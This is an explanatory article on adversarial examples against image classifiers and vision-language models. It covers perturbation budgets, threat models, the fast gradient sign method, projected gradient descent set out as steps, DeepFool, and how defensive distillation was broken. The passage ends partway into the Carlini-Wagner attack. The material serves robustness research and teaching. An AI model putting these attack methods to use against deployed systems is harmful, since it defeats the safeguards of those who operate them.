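# Adversarial examples for image classifiers and captioners: how the attacks work and why robustness is overestimated

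## What an adversarial example is and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong but a person still reads it the same way. Most of the research concerns images. A network that correctly labels a photograph "dog" may label a nearly identical copy "cat", often with high confidence, if an attacker has made a few thousand tiny, well-chosen changes to the pixels. Image captioners, which write a sentence about a picture instead of choosing a label, fail in the same way, as do vision-language models, which are large language models that also take images.

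Researchers have known of the effect in deep networks since 2013. There are more than 3,000 papers on it, according to *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models. Much of this literature is a debate about how to measure robustness, because it is surprisingly hard to tell whether a defence works.

### Pixels, logits and the input gradient

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, green and blue value at each pixel, which makes 3,072 values. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide the values by 255 to put them between 0 and 1. The picture is then a point, x, in a space with 3,072 dimensions.

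The classifier is a function that takes this point and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 for "dog", "cat" and "truck" become 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, here "dog".

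Training also needs a number, called the loss, that measures how wrong an output is. The common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the picture shows a dog and 2.17 if it shows a cat. During training, a computer calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, while keeping the images fixed.

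An attacker swaps the two. The weights stay fixed, and the attacker computes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the input. That gives 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel value. If g is this gradient and δ is a small change to the image, then

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g₃₀₇₂δ₃₀₇₂.

Each term of that sum is usually negligible, but the attacker can choose the sign of every δᵢ to match the sign of gᵢ, so that all 3,072 terms increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step, while stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label instead lowers the loss computed for that label.

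### The perturbation budget

If δ had no limit, the attacker could paste a cat over the dog. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes.

A robustness figure means little without its norm and its budget, ε. The usual ℓ∞ budget for a 32×32 colour image is 8/255, or about 0.031, so each value may go up or down by at most eight of the 255 steps between its minimum and its maximum. The attacker may change all 3,072 values by the full amount, which gives the change an ℓ2 length of 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.74. The leaderboard of Croce and colleagues also has an ℓ2 track for these images, with a budget of 0.5. Spread evenly, that allows a change of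 only about 2.3/255 per value, but the attacker may also use it all to change one value by half its range.

Four image datasets recur in this literature. MNIST contains 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. ImageNet is a much larger set of photographs, and its standard version has 1,000 classes. Networks often take ImageNet images at 224×224 pixels (150,528 values), and the usual ℓ∞ budget for them is 4/255. MSCOCO, the standard dataset for captioners, contains photographs of everyday scenes, each with several human-written captions.

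Ordinary networks fail well below the full budget. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with no defence and attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Accuracy fell from 91.67% on clean images to 39.15% at ε = 1/255, which is a single step on the scale that image files use. It was 6.46% at 2/255 and zero at 8/255. The accuracy of a larger network, which they trained on 224×224 photographs of birds, fell from 73.72% to 0.15% at 1/255. This steeper drop may be partly because larger images add more terms to the sum above, but telling 200 species of bird apart is also a harder task.

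### Threat models

The budget limits the attacker's capabilities, which are one part of what security researchers call a threat model. The other parts are the attacker's goals and knowledge, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences.

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong output, while a targeted attack seeks one output chosen in advance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes an untargeted attack as a shortcut for running a targeted attack on every possible class and keeping the result closest to the original image. Causing any error is therefore never harder than causing a specific one, so a low success rate for targeted attacks is a poor measure of how often the model can be wrong.

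Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, or no access at all, in which case the attacker crafts images on another model and hopes they also fool the target. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, adds a grey-box category for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its weights.

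Carlini and colleagues defend giving the attacker the weights by citing Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that says to assume the enemy knows how the system works and to keep secret only something small and easy to replace, like a key. There is also a practical reason to do so, since an attacker who has the weights can run every black-box attack as well. A model that truly withstands white-box attackers therefore withstands black-box attackers too, but withstanding black-box attackers doesn't guarantee robustness to white-box ones.

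The attacker must also stay within the threat model. If the claim is that a defence withstands ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, only an adversarial example within that limit disproves it. An example that is small in ℓ∞ but exceeds the ℓ2 limit may still be useful research, since it shows that the claim was narrow.

### Does a small norm mean that nobody notices?

Researchers want to allow only changes that make no difference to a person. No formula captures that, and asking a person about every candidate image would be far too slow. They use a norm instead, because a computer can calculate it almost instantly and two laboratories will always get the same value. Carlini and colleagues also point out that a claim of robustness without a precise threat model is often impossible to refute. So the field picks a bound ε on the norm, small enough that the true class is assumed never to change within it.

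The assumption is doubtful in both directions. For one thing, people can see some small changes. Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 people 50 bird pictures each and asked which ones had been altered. People nearly always missed changes of 1/255, but they caught changes of 8/255 more than 80% of the time. But in a study in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacking commercial vision-language models, participants flagged only 27.4% of altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

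Both results may well be right, because the two studies used different pictures and attacks. A second experiment in the 2026 paper suggests how much the attack matters. Ten participants looked at 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget ε of 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and 30% of those from another, so ε alone does not determine how altered an image looks to people.

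Visible noise is a mild problem if a person can still see a dog, but a change that alters what the person sees is worse. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, built CIFAR-10 images that stayed within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and were meant to mislead people as well as the network. Participants labelled 91% of clean images correctly, 79% of ordinary adversarial examples and 36% of the purpose-built ones. A budget of 0.1 is about three times the 8/255 used today, so this result does not show that the current budget is too large. But *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports similar cases at 8/255, including a house that came to look like a road. That paper relies on its authors' own inspection of the images, and the classifier under attack was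 unusual.

Another weakness of the ℓ2 norm is that it can rate a change that leaves a digit legible as larger than one that turns it into a different digit. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, showed this on MNIST with a 7 and a 9 that are only 3.21 apart in ℓ2. Changing each of a digit's 784 pixels by 0.3 is an ℓ2 change of 8.4, although the digit generally stays legible. An ℓ2 budget large enough to allow this noise would therefore also let an attacker turn that 7 into that 9. In ℓ∞, the noise is the smaller change, at 0.3, while the 7 and the 9 are 0.996 apart. This is one reason ℓ∞ became the usual choice.

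Rotating or shifting a picture slightly changes almost every pixel value, yet people barely notice. In two 32×32 examples that Sharif and colleagues measured, the ℓ2 distance was at least 15.83, more than thirty times the standard budget, but the pictures still plainly showed the same dog and the same horse. Such changes can alter a network's prediction. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) moved ImageNet pictures by one pixel and checked whether the top label changed. With ordinary crops, it changed about 5% to 14% of the time in three common networks. When they shrank the picture and set it in a black frame, the figure came close to 30% for some networks. The test applied a one-pixel shift to every picture without searching for a harmful one.

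Researchers have been slow to find a better measure than the p-norm. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several measures with the point at which people just notice a difference, and none matched well. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that LPIPS, a distance computed from the internal features of a neural network, closely matched people's judgments. But using LPIPS makes the measurement depend on a second neural network, and norms remain the standard. Carlini and colleagues give the best argument for norms, which is that a model that fails a norm-based test will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, although passing does not make it safe against them.

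### Why a failed attack proves so little

Robust accuracy, in the strict sense, is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation of size at most ε, the perturbation budget.

Robustness is harder to measure than ordinary accuracy because it depends on every allowed version of an image. Counting correct answers on a few thousand test images is enough to estimate ordinary accuracy, but random sampling can easily miss a worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. Checking every possibility is not feasible either. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 stored values can take up to 17 levels, so the number of allowed pictures can run to nearly 3,800 digits. Croce and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard even for very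 small networks, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general.

Researchers run an attack and count the images on which it fails. When the attack succeeds, the altered image is proof, because anyone can feed it to the model. When it fails, there may be no adversarial example within the budget for that image, or there may be many that the attack missed.

Suppose a model labels 100 test images correctly. A weak attack breaks 30 of them, and somebody reports a robust accuracy of 70%. A stronger attack with the same budget then breaks 80 on the same model. The model's robust accuracy is therefore at most 20%, and this was already true when the 70% was reported. A third attack can only lower this bound or leave it unchanged. It can lower the bound even if it is weaker overall. If it breaks just five images, but all five are among the 20 that survived the second attack, the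 bound falls to 15%.

Every attack therefore gives an upper bound on robustness, so any error makes the defence look more robust than it is. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the gap between the true risk and the measured risk the model's "obscurity" to that attack. One ImageNet defence they retested had 75% accuracy under attack in its original evaluation and 0% in theirs. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

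A lower bound on robustness requires a proof. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within a stated size changes the prediction. If a certificate covers 10 of the 100 images and the best attack fails on 15, the true figure is between 10% and 15%. In practice the gap is often much wider, because certificates tend to understate robustness, sometimes badly.

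## 2013 to 2015: the discovery and the one-step attack

Until 2013, most researchers assumed that a network which labels new images well must also give stable labels to images very similar to those it was trained on. If it could recognise dogs it had never seen, it should also recognise a slightly altered copy of a dog photograph from its training set. Theorists were more interested in harder cases, such as the same object from a new angle, where most of the pixels differ. Goodfellow recalls in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that before about 2013, vision systems got so many ordinary pictures wrong that few people cared about mistakes on doctored ones.

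### The search for the nearest mistake

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a barely visible change to an image can switch the label a network gives it. According to *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), Szegedy's team was trying to find out what networks had learned, not studying security. The team looked for the smallest change that would switch an image's label, and expected to see the background or the shape of the object change.

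Call the image x, the change r and the chosen wrong label l. The problem is to

minimise ‖r‖₂ such that the network labels x + r as l, and every value of x + r lies between 0 and 1.

The second condition, the "box", keeps the result a valid picture. The first is awkward, because a label switches abruptly and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with the loss for the wrong label:

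minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

A larger c keeps the change smaller but may leave the label as it was. They solved the problem for different values of c with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates curvature from successive gradients, and looked for the smallest change that produced label l. A network's loss can have many local minima, so the answer is only approximate and a closer adversarial example may exist.

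"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) describes attacks on several small MNIST networks, AlexNet (then a leading ImageNet network) and QuocNet, which had about a billion parameters and was trained on about 10 million YouTube images. The attacks produced an adversarial example for every image tried. For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images, measured as the root-mean-square change per value, was 0.0065, or about 1.7 on the 0-to-255 scale used in image files. The paper shows a random selection of these images, all of which AlexNet labelled "ostrich".

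On MNIST, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units misread only 1.64% of test digits. An average adversarial distortion of 0.058 reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. That is an ℓ2 length of about 1.6, or half the distance between the 7 and the 9 that Goodfellow measured. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the same network, so anyone testing it only with random noise would have concluded that it was stable.

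The examples also fooled other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on one half and network C, which had A's layout, on the other. When they altered test digits just enough to fool A, B misclassified 26.2% of them and C misclassified 5.9%, compared with 2% to 3% of clean digits. When they scaled the same changes up to a distortion of 0.1, those figures rose to 98% and 43%, while error rates stayed below 3% with random noise of that size. The smallest change that fools A only just crosses A's decision boundary, which is probably why so few of the unscaled examples fooled C. Attackers later used this transferability to fool models whose weights they could not see.

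Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation, but they suggested that adversarial examples are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely scattered that there is one near virtually every image, much as there is a rational number near every real number. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight main layers can amplify a change. The product of these limits is about 790,000. A large product doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, but a small enough one would rule them out. This is an early form of the reasoning behind certified robustness.

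### Parallel work in computer security

Spam researchers ran into a version of this problem in 2004. A linear spam filter adds up a weight for each word, and Biggio and Roli describe how a few changes to the most heavily weighted words could get a message past the filter while leaving it readable. Some researchers hoped non-linear classifiers would be safer. As late as 2013, Šrndić and Laskov tested a non-linear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the files, but the attack was suited to linear classifiers.

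In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) designed an attack for non-linear classifiers. The detector gives each file a score, positive for malicious and negative for legitimate. The attack lowers this score by gradient descent, and if a step takes the modified file beyond a set distance from the original, the attack moves it back to the edge of the allowed region. Projected gradient descent (PGD), now a standard attack on image classifiers, works the same way.

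Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make the classifier err. Biggio and colleagues instead looked for the most confident mistake within a limit on the size of the change, because a defender could adjust the threshold to catch a file that had barely crossed the boundary. Today's tests with a fixed budget ε are closer to Biggio's approach.

The detectors that Biggio and colleagues attacked counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a PDF. Keywords are easy to add to a PDF but hard to remove, so the attack could only add them. Five to ten additions nearly always got a file past a linear support vector machine, a classifier that compares a weighted sum with a threshold. An attacker without access to the detector could train a copy on 100 files and do almost as well. Biggio and colleagues also made a linear classifier classify a handwritten 3 as a 7,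 even though the altered digit did not look much like a 7.

Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool. Biggio and colleagues traced this to the gradient of the network's score, which was close to zero far from the decision boundary, so the attack stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones, the attack worked far better. The apparent robustness came largely from a gradient that was no use to the attacker, and the same problem later misled many people who tested defences.

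Biggio and colleagues published before Szegedy and colleagues, whose paper appeared in late 2013. Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write Szegedy's paper, calls the two discoveries concurrent, and his earliest written record of Szegedy's work is an e-mail from 2012. Biggio and Roli object to histories that start the field with deep networks, and they have a good case on gradient-based evasion. Szegedy and colleagues contributed the finding that the best image networks of the day misclassified ordinary photographs after changes that people could hardly see.

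### The fast gradient sign method

L-BFGS was slow. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) timed it at more than 50 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image on a laptop. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced the search with a single step, which took 0.18 seconds in the same test.

The method follows from the first-order expansion given earlier, in which a small change δ to an image with n values raises the loss by about g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ. An ℓ∞ budget limits each δᵢ separately, so the sum is largest when every δᵢ has the full size ε and the sign of gᵢ. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

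x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y)).

Here y is the correct label, ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the image, and "sign" turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1 (or 0, if the entry is zero). Under the approximation, this step raises the loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), the most possible within the budget. A value that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly, because the ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change. With an ℓ2 budget, the best step is along the gradient itself.

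For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the one-step attack finds the exact worst-case perturbation for a given ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

### The linear argument in numbers

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough for the same attack to work. Designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. A common example is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

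In a linear model with weights w₁, …, wₙ, adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the output by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. If each δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, the output changes by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. This change grows with the number of inputs, n, even though each input value changes by only ε.

Suppose an ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 0.007. Changing one value by ε shifts the output up or down by 0.00007. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the total shift is 0.00007 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the signs are random, most of the shifts cancel out, and the typical total is 0.00007 × √150,528, or about 0.03.

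If the output is the difference between two logits, a shift of 10.5 multiplies the odds of the wrong class by more than 36,000, while a shift of 0.03 changes them by about 3%. Random noise would have to change each value by about 2.7 to match the chosen perturbation, but the whole range from darkest to brightest is only 1. The size of these shifts depends on the assumed weights, and networks with more inputs may well have smaller weights. But when the weights are equal in size, the chosen perturbation always shifts the output √n times as much as the random one, which is 388 times here.

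### The panda and the first adversarial training

The field's best-known example comes from the same paper. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Goodfellow explains in a blog post, *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, that the change was made to the 32-bit numbers the network received and was too small to alter the 8-bit version used for publication, so saving the picture in 8-bit form would have erased the attack. This hardly matters in practice, because changes of a single 8-bit step were enough to fool Redgrave and Czajka's bird classifier nearly every time.

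On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25, a quarter of the full pixel range. People can still read the altered digits easily because the originals are almost pure black and white. A linear softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

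They then trained the maxout network on such examples. Szegedy and colleagues had tried this already, but L-BFGS was too slow for extensive experiments. With the one-step attack, Goodfellow and colleagues could make new examples against the current weights throughout training, and they minimised

½ loss(x, y) + ½ loss(x′, y).

Adversarial training reduced the error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size had almost no effect, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Adversarial training also reduced the error rate on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.782% over five runs. These gains on clean digits are small, since 0.1% of the test set is ten digits. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) described adversarial training as a min-max problem, in which the network is trained to minimise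 the loss under the worst allowed perturbation.

The 17.9% error rate is for only one attack, and another result in the paper suggests that this attack was weak. The attack used the newly trained network's own gradient, and a good white-box attack of this kind should never do worse than one made for a different network. Yet digits altered to fool the original network had a slightly higher error rate on the new one, 19.6%.

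### What the linear account explains

The linear account explains why random noise is harmless and why simple linear classifiers fail too, neither of which the complexity of deep networks can easily explain. It also places adversarial examples in broad regions rather than the scattered pockets Szegedy described. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along the attack direction, the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε.

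This view would also explain transfer, because models that learn the same task learn similar weights and so are vulnerable to similar perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with examples made for the maxout network. A linear softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network in 84.6% of the cases where both made a mistake. The figure was 54.3% for an RBF network, which is far from linear because its units respond only near particular points. These results support a shared linear component but leave many of the mistakes unexplained.

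Later measurements also cast doubt on the account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were less linear along the attack direction than along random ones. The attack can still work because the loss only has to rise along that direction, whether or not it rises linearly.

### Why one step is a weak attack

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues objected in 2015 that a single gradient step gives only a coarse approximation of the smallest perturbation. Their own method, which recomputes the gradient at each step, fooled GoogLeNet with changes about 25 times smaller in ℓ2 than those of the fast gradient sign method. Measuring in ℓ2 exaggerates the gap, because the one-step attack changes every value by the full ε, which adds up to a large ℓ2 length. But they also found that on some datasets the one-step attack could not fool the network on every image, however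 large they made ε.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) compared one-step and multi-step attacks more fairly by giving both the same ℓ∞ budget. They attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet network, with either one step towards the label to which it assigned the lowest probability or up to 20 small steps. The network's accuracy on clean images was 77% to 78%, with or without one-step adversarial training.

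| Training | Attack | ε = 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One step | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Ordinary | Many steps | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial, one-step | One step | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Adversarial, one-step | Many steps | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Against the ordinary network, the one-step attack stops improving at a budget of 4/255 and is slightly worse at 16/255. A larger budget still allows every smaller change, so the attack gets worse only because its straight-line approximation fails over longer distances. After adversarial training, the network looks almost immune to the one-step attack at 16/255, but an attack with many steps reduces its accuracy to 1.5%.

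Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explain in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* how training can produce this result. The loss on one-step examples can fall because the network becomes robust, or because the loss becomes so sharply curved around each image that the gradient there points in a poor direction. They retested Kurakin's trained network and found the sharp curvature. The network mislabelled 26.6% of images altered with its own gradient, but 35% to 36% of images altered to fool other networks. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient made the one-step attack much stronger. One-step training later came close to training with many steps, but according to *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020), it worked only with particular step sizes and was sensitive to the network's architecture.

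## 2015 to 2017: attacks by optimisation and the first broken defences

Between 2015 and 2017, researchers replaced the single gradient step with attacks that optimise the perturbation over many steps. Some try to maximise the loss within a fixed perturbation budget, while others look for the smallest change that causes an error. These attacks soon broke defences that had looked almost perfect.

### Projected gradient descent

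Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the fast gradient sign method in small steps. Each step changed every pixel value by 1/255, then clipped any value that had moved more than ε from its original. With ε set to 8/255, they took ten steps, two more than a value needs to reach the limit.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that this is essentially projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimisation under constraints. They added random starting points. The full algorithm for an ℓ∞ budget is:

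1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every value of the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image and move every value by a step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget. Any value more than ε from its original goes back to the limit, and every value stays between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from a new random point, and count the attack as successful if any run fools the model.

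Steps 2 and 3 together are

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(xₜ, y))),

where Π is the projection. Kurakin's version starts from the unaltered image and runs once. An attack library, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), implements it as PGD without the random start.

A picture with two grey pixels shows what the extra steps achieve. Let a and b be the changes to the two pixels in units of 1/255, with a budget of 8 and a step of 4. Suppose that the wrong class's logit minus the right class's logit is

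m = −0.8 + 0.1a + 0.2b − 0.04ab.

The classifier errs when m is above zero, and with only two classes the loss rises whenever m does. At the unaltered picture, m rises with both a and b, so the one-step attack sets both to 8. But the last term then outweighs the gains, and m falls to −0.96. The classifier is now further from an error than before. PGD recomputes the slopes as it goes:

| Stage | a | b | m |
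|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 2 | −3 | −0.96 |
| Step 1 | 6 | 1 | −0.24 |
| Step 2 | 8 (projected from 10) | −3 | 0.36 |
| Step 3 | 8 (projected from 12) | −7 | 0.84 |
| Step 4 | 8 (projected from 12) | −8 (projected from −11) | 0.96 |

After the first step, a is large enough that raising b lowers m, so the attack reverses direction on b and succeeds at step 2. Steps after the fourth don't help, because the run is stuck in a corner. A restart from a = −3, b = 5 reaches the opposite corner in two steps, where m is 2.56. If the constant in the formula were −2 instead of −0.8, only the restart would succeed.

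Real networks show the same effects. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network on PGD examples and then attacked it, with ε = 0.3. Its accuracy was 95.6% against the one-step attack, 93.2% against 40 steps from one starting point, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 starting points.

Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar values of the loss, which led the team to conjecture that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that a few isolated points with much higher loss might exist. The conjecture assumes that the gradient is informative, which some defences prevent. Even so, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack.

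Taking many steps doesn't guarantee a strong attack. In one of Kurakin's tests on Inception v3, with a budget of 16/255, the untargeted iterative attack left accuracy at 28.4%. The version that steered each image towards its least likely label left 1.0%. Any image labelled as the chosen wrong class also counts as an untargeted success, so most of that 28.4% came from a poor search. (Each figure is for 102 randomly chosen images, so the comparison is rough.)

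The strongest attack on digital images weakened the most when Kurakin and colleagues printed the images and photographed them with a phone. The classifier's accuracy rose from 1.0% to 60.0% under the iterative least-likely-label attack, but stayed at about 36% under the one-step attack. They suggested that iterative attacks make subtler changes, which printing and photography are more likely to destroy.

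### DeepFool: walking to the nearest boundary

DeepFool, the 2015 attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. It treats the network as linear around the current image, which makes the distance to each class boundary easy to calculate. For each wrong class, the distance is the gap between its logit and the current class's logit, divided by the ℓ2 length of the difference between their gradients.

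Suppose the score for "dog" is 2 higher than for "cat" and 3 higher than for "truck", and the gradient differences have lengths of 4 and 10. The estimated boundaries are 0.5 and 0.3 away, so the attack moves the image towards "truck" even though "cat" has the second-highest score. When the image reaches the estimated boundary, the attack recomputes the gradients and repeats the process until the label changes. It then enlarges the total change by 2% to make sure the image has crossed the boundary.

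On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool changed images by an average of 2.3% of their ℓ2 length, compared with 2.4% for L-BFGS, and took only about a second per image. DeepFool is greedy and may miss the true minimum, so its distances are also upper bounds.

### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed a defence that seemed to stop attacks almost completely. Distillation was originally a way to shrink a network by training a small one to copy a large one's output probabilities. In defensive distillation, both networks have the same architecture.

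The method depends on a number called the temperature, T. The softmax function divides every logit by T before it computes the probabilities. Ordinary softmax has T = 1. At T = 100, the logits of 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give almost equal probabilities of 33.9%, 33.2% and 32.9%.

The defender trains a first network at a high temperature T and records its probabilities for every training image. The defender then trains a second network at the same temperature, using those probabilities instead of the original labels, and sets T back to 1 before using it. Papernot and colleagues reasoned that a badly written 7 might carry the label "60% seven, 40% one", and that such labels would discourage the second network from fitting its training data too tightly.

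They tested this with their own attack, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. The attack could alter at most 112 input values per image, and they tried to get each of 100 images misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes. At a temperature of T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature they tried.

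The gradients shrank by factors of more than 10³⁰. For 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰, compared with eight images for the ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence that the network had become smoother around each image. They acknowledged that other attacks might still work, but argued that the defence would not "start an arms race". They wrote that existing attacks were approximately optimal whatever the model, and that it was unclear how an attacker could exploit knowledge of the defence. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also resisted the fast gradient sign method.

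### Why the gradients vanished

That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, gave a less favourable explanation for the tiny gradients. A network trained at T = 100 can produce confident probabilities only if its logits are about 100 times larger than usual. In their experiment, the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 for an ordinary MNIST network and 482 for a distilled one. Setting T back to 1 removes the division by T but leaves the logits large.

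Suppose the distilled network's logits are 300 for "dog", 100 for "cat" and 0 for "truck". At T = 1, the probability of "cat" is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the probability of "dog" rounds to exactly 1. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the class's probability, minus 1 for the correct class, "dog". Every slope is therefore zero, and so is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The fast gradient sign method then adds ε times zero and returns the original image.

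Defensive distillation does not remove adversarial examples. An attacker can put the division by T back without changing any label, because dividing the logits by a positive constant never changes which one is largest. Carlini and Wagner did this, made two minor changes to the few-pixel attack, and reached the chosen label on 96.4% of MNIST images by changing about 36 pixels on average. The same modified attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network.

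*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later found that attacks older and simpler than Carlini and Wagner's could also get past the defence if they were targeted. This may be because the slope of a targeted loss doesn't vanish, provided the software computes the loss from the logits and not from the rounded probabilities. For a loss that rewards "cat", the slope for the "cat" logit is the probability of "cat" minus 1, or about −1 here.

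Restoring the division by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

A repaired attack on one defence was useful, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which followed in August 2016, offered a general one. Its main version looks for the smallest ℓ2 change δ that gives an image x the chosen label t:

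minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

This has the same form as Szegedy's problem, but the weight c now multiplies the second term, and a function f replaces the loss. The function measures how far the image is from getting label t.

**The logit margin.** Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of f and built the attack on the best:

f(x′) = max(largest logit among the other classes − logit of t, −κ).

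If the logits are 3, 1 and 0, and the target class "cat" has the logit of 1, then f is 3 − 1 = 2. It falls to zero when the "cat" logit equals the highest of the others. If κ is 0, f can fall no further, and from then on only the distance term matters. If κ is 5, f keeps falling until the "cat" logit is 5 above the highest of the others. A larger κ makes the classifier more confident in its mistake but requires a larger change to the image.

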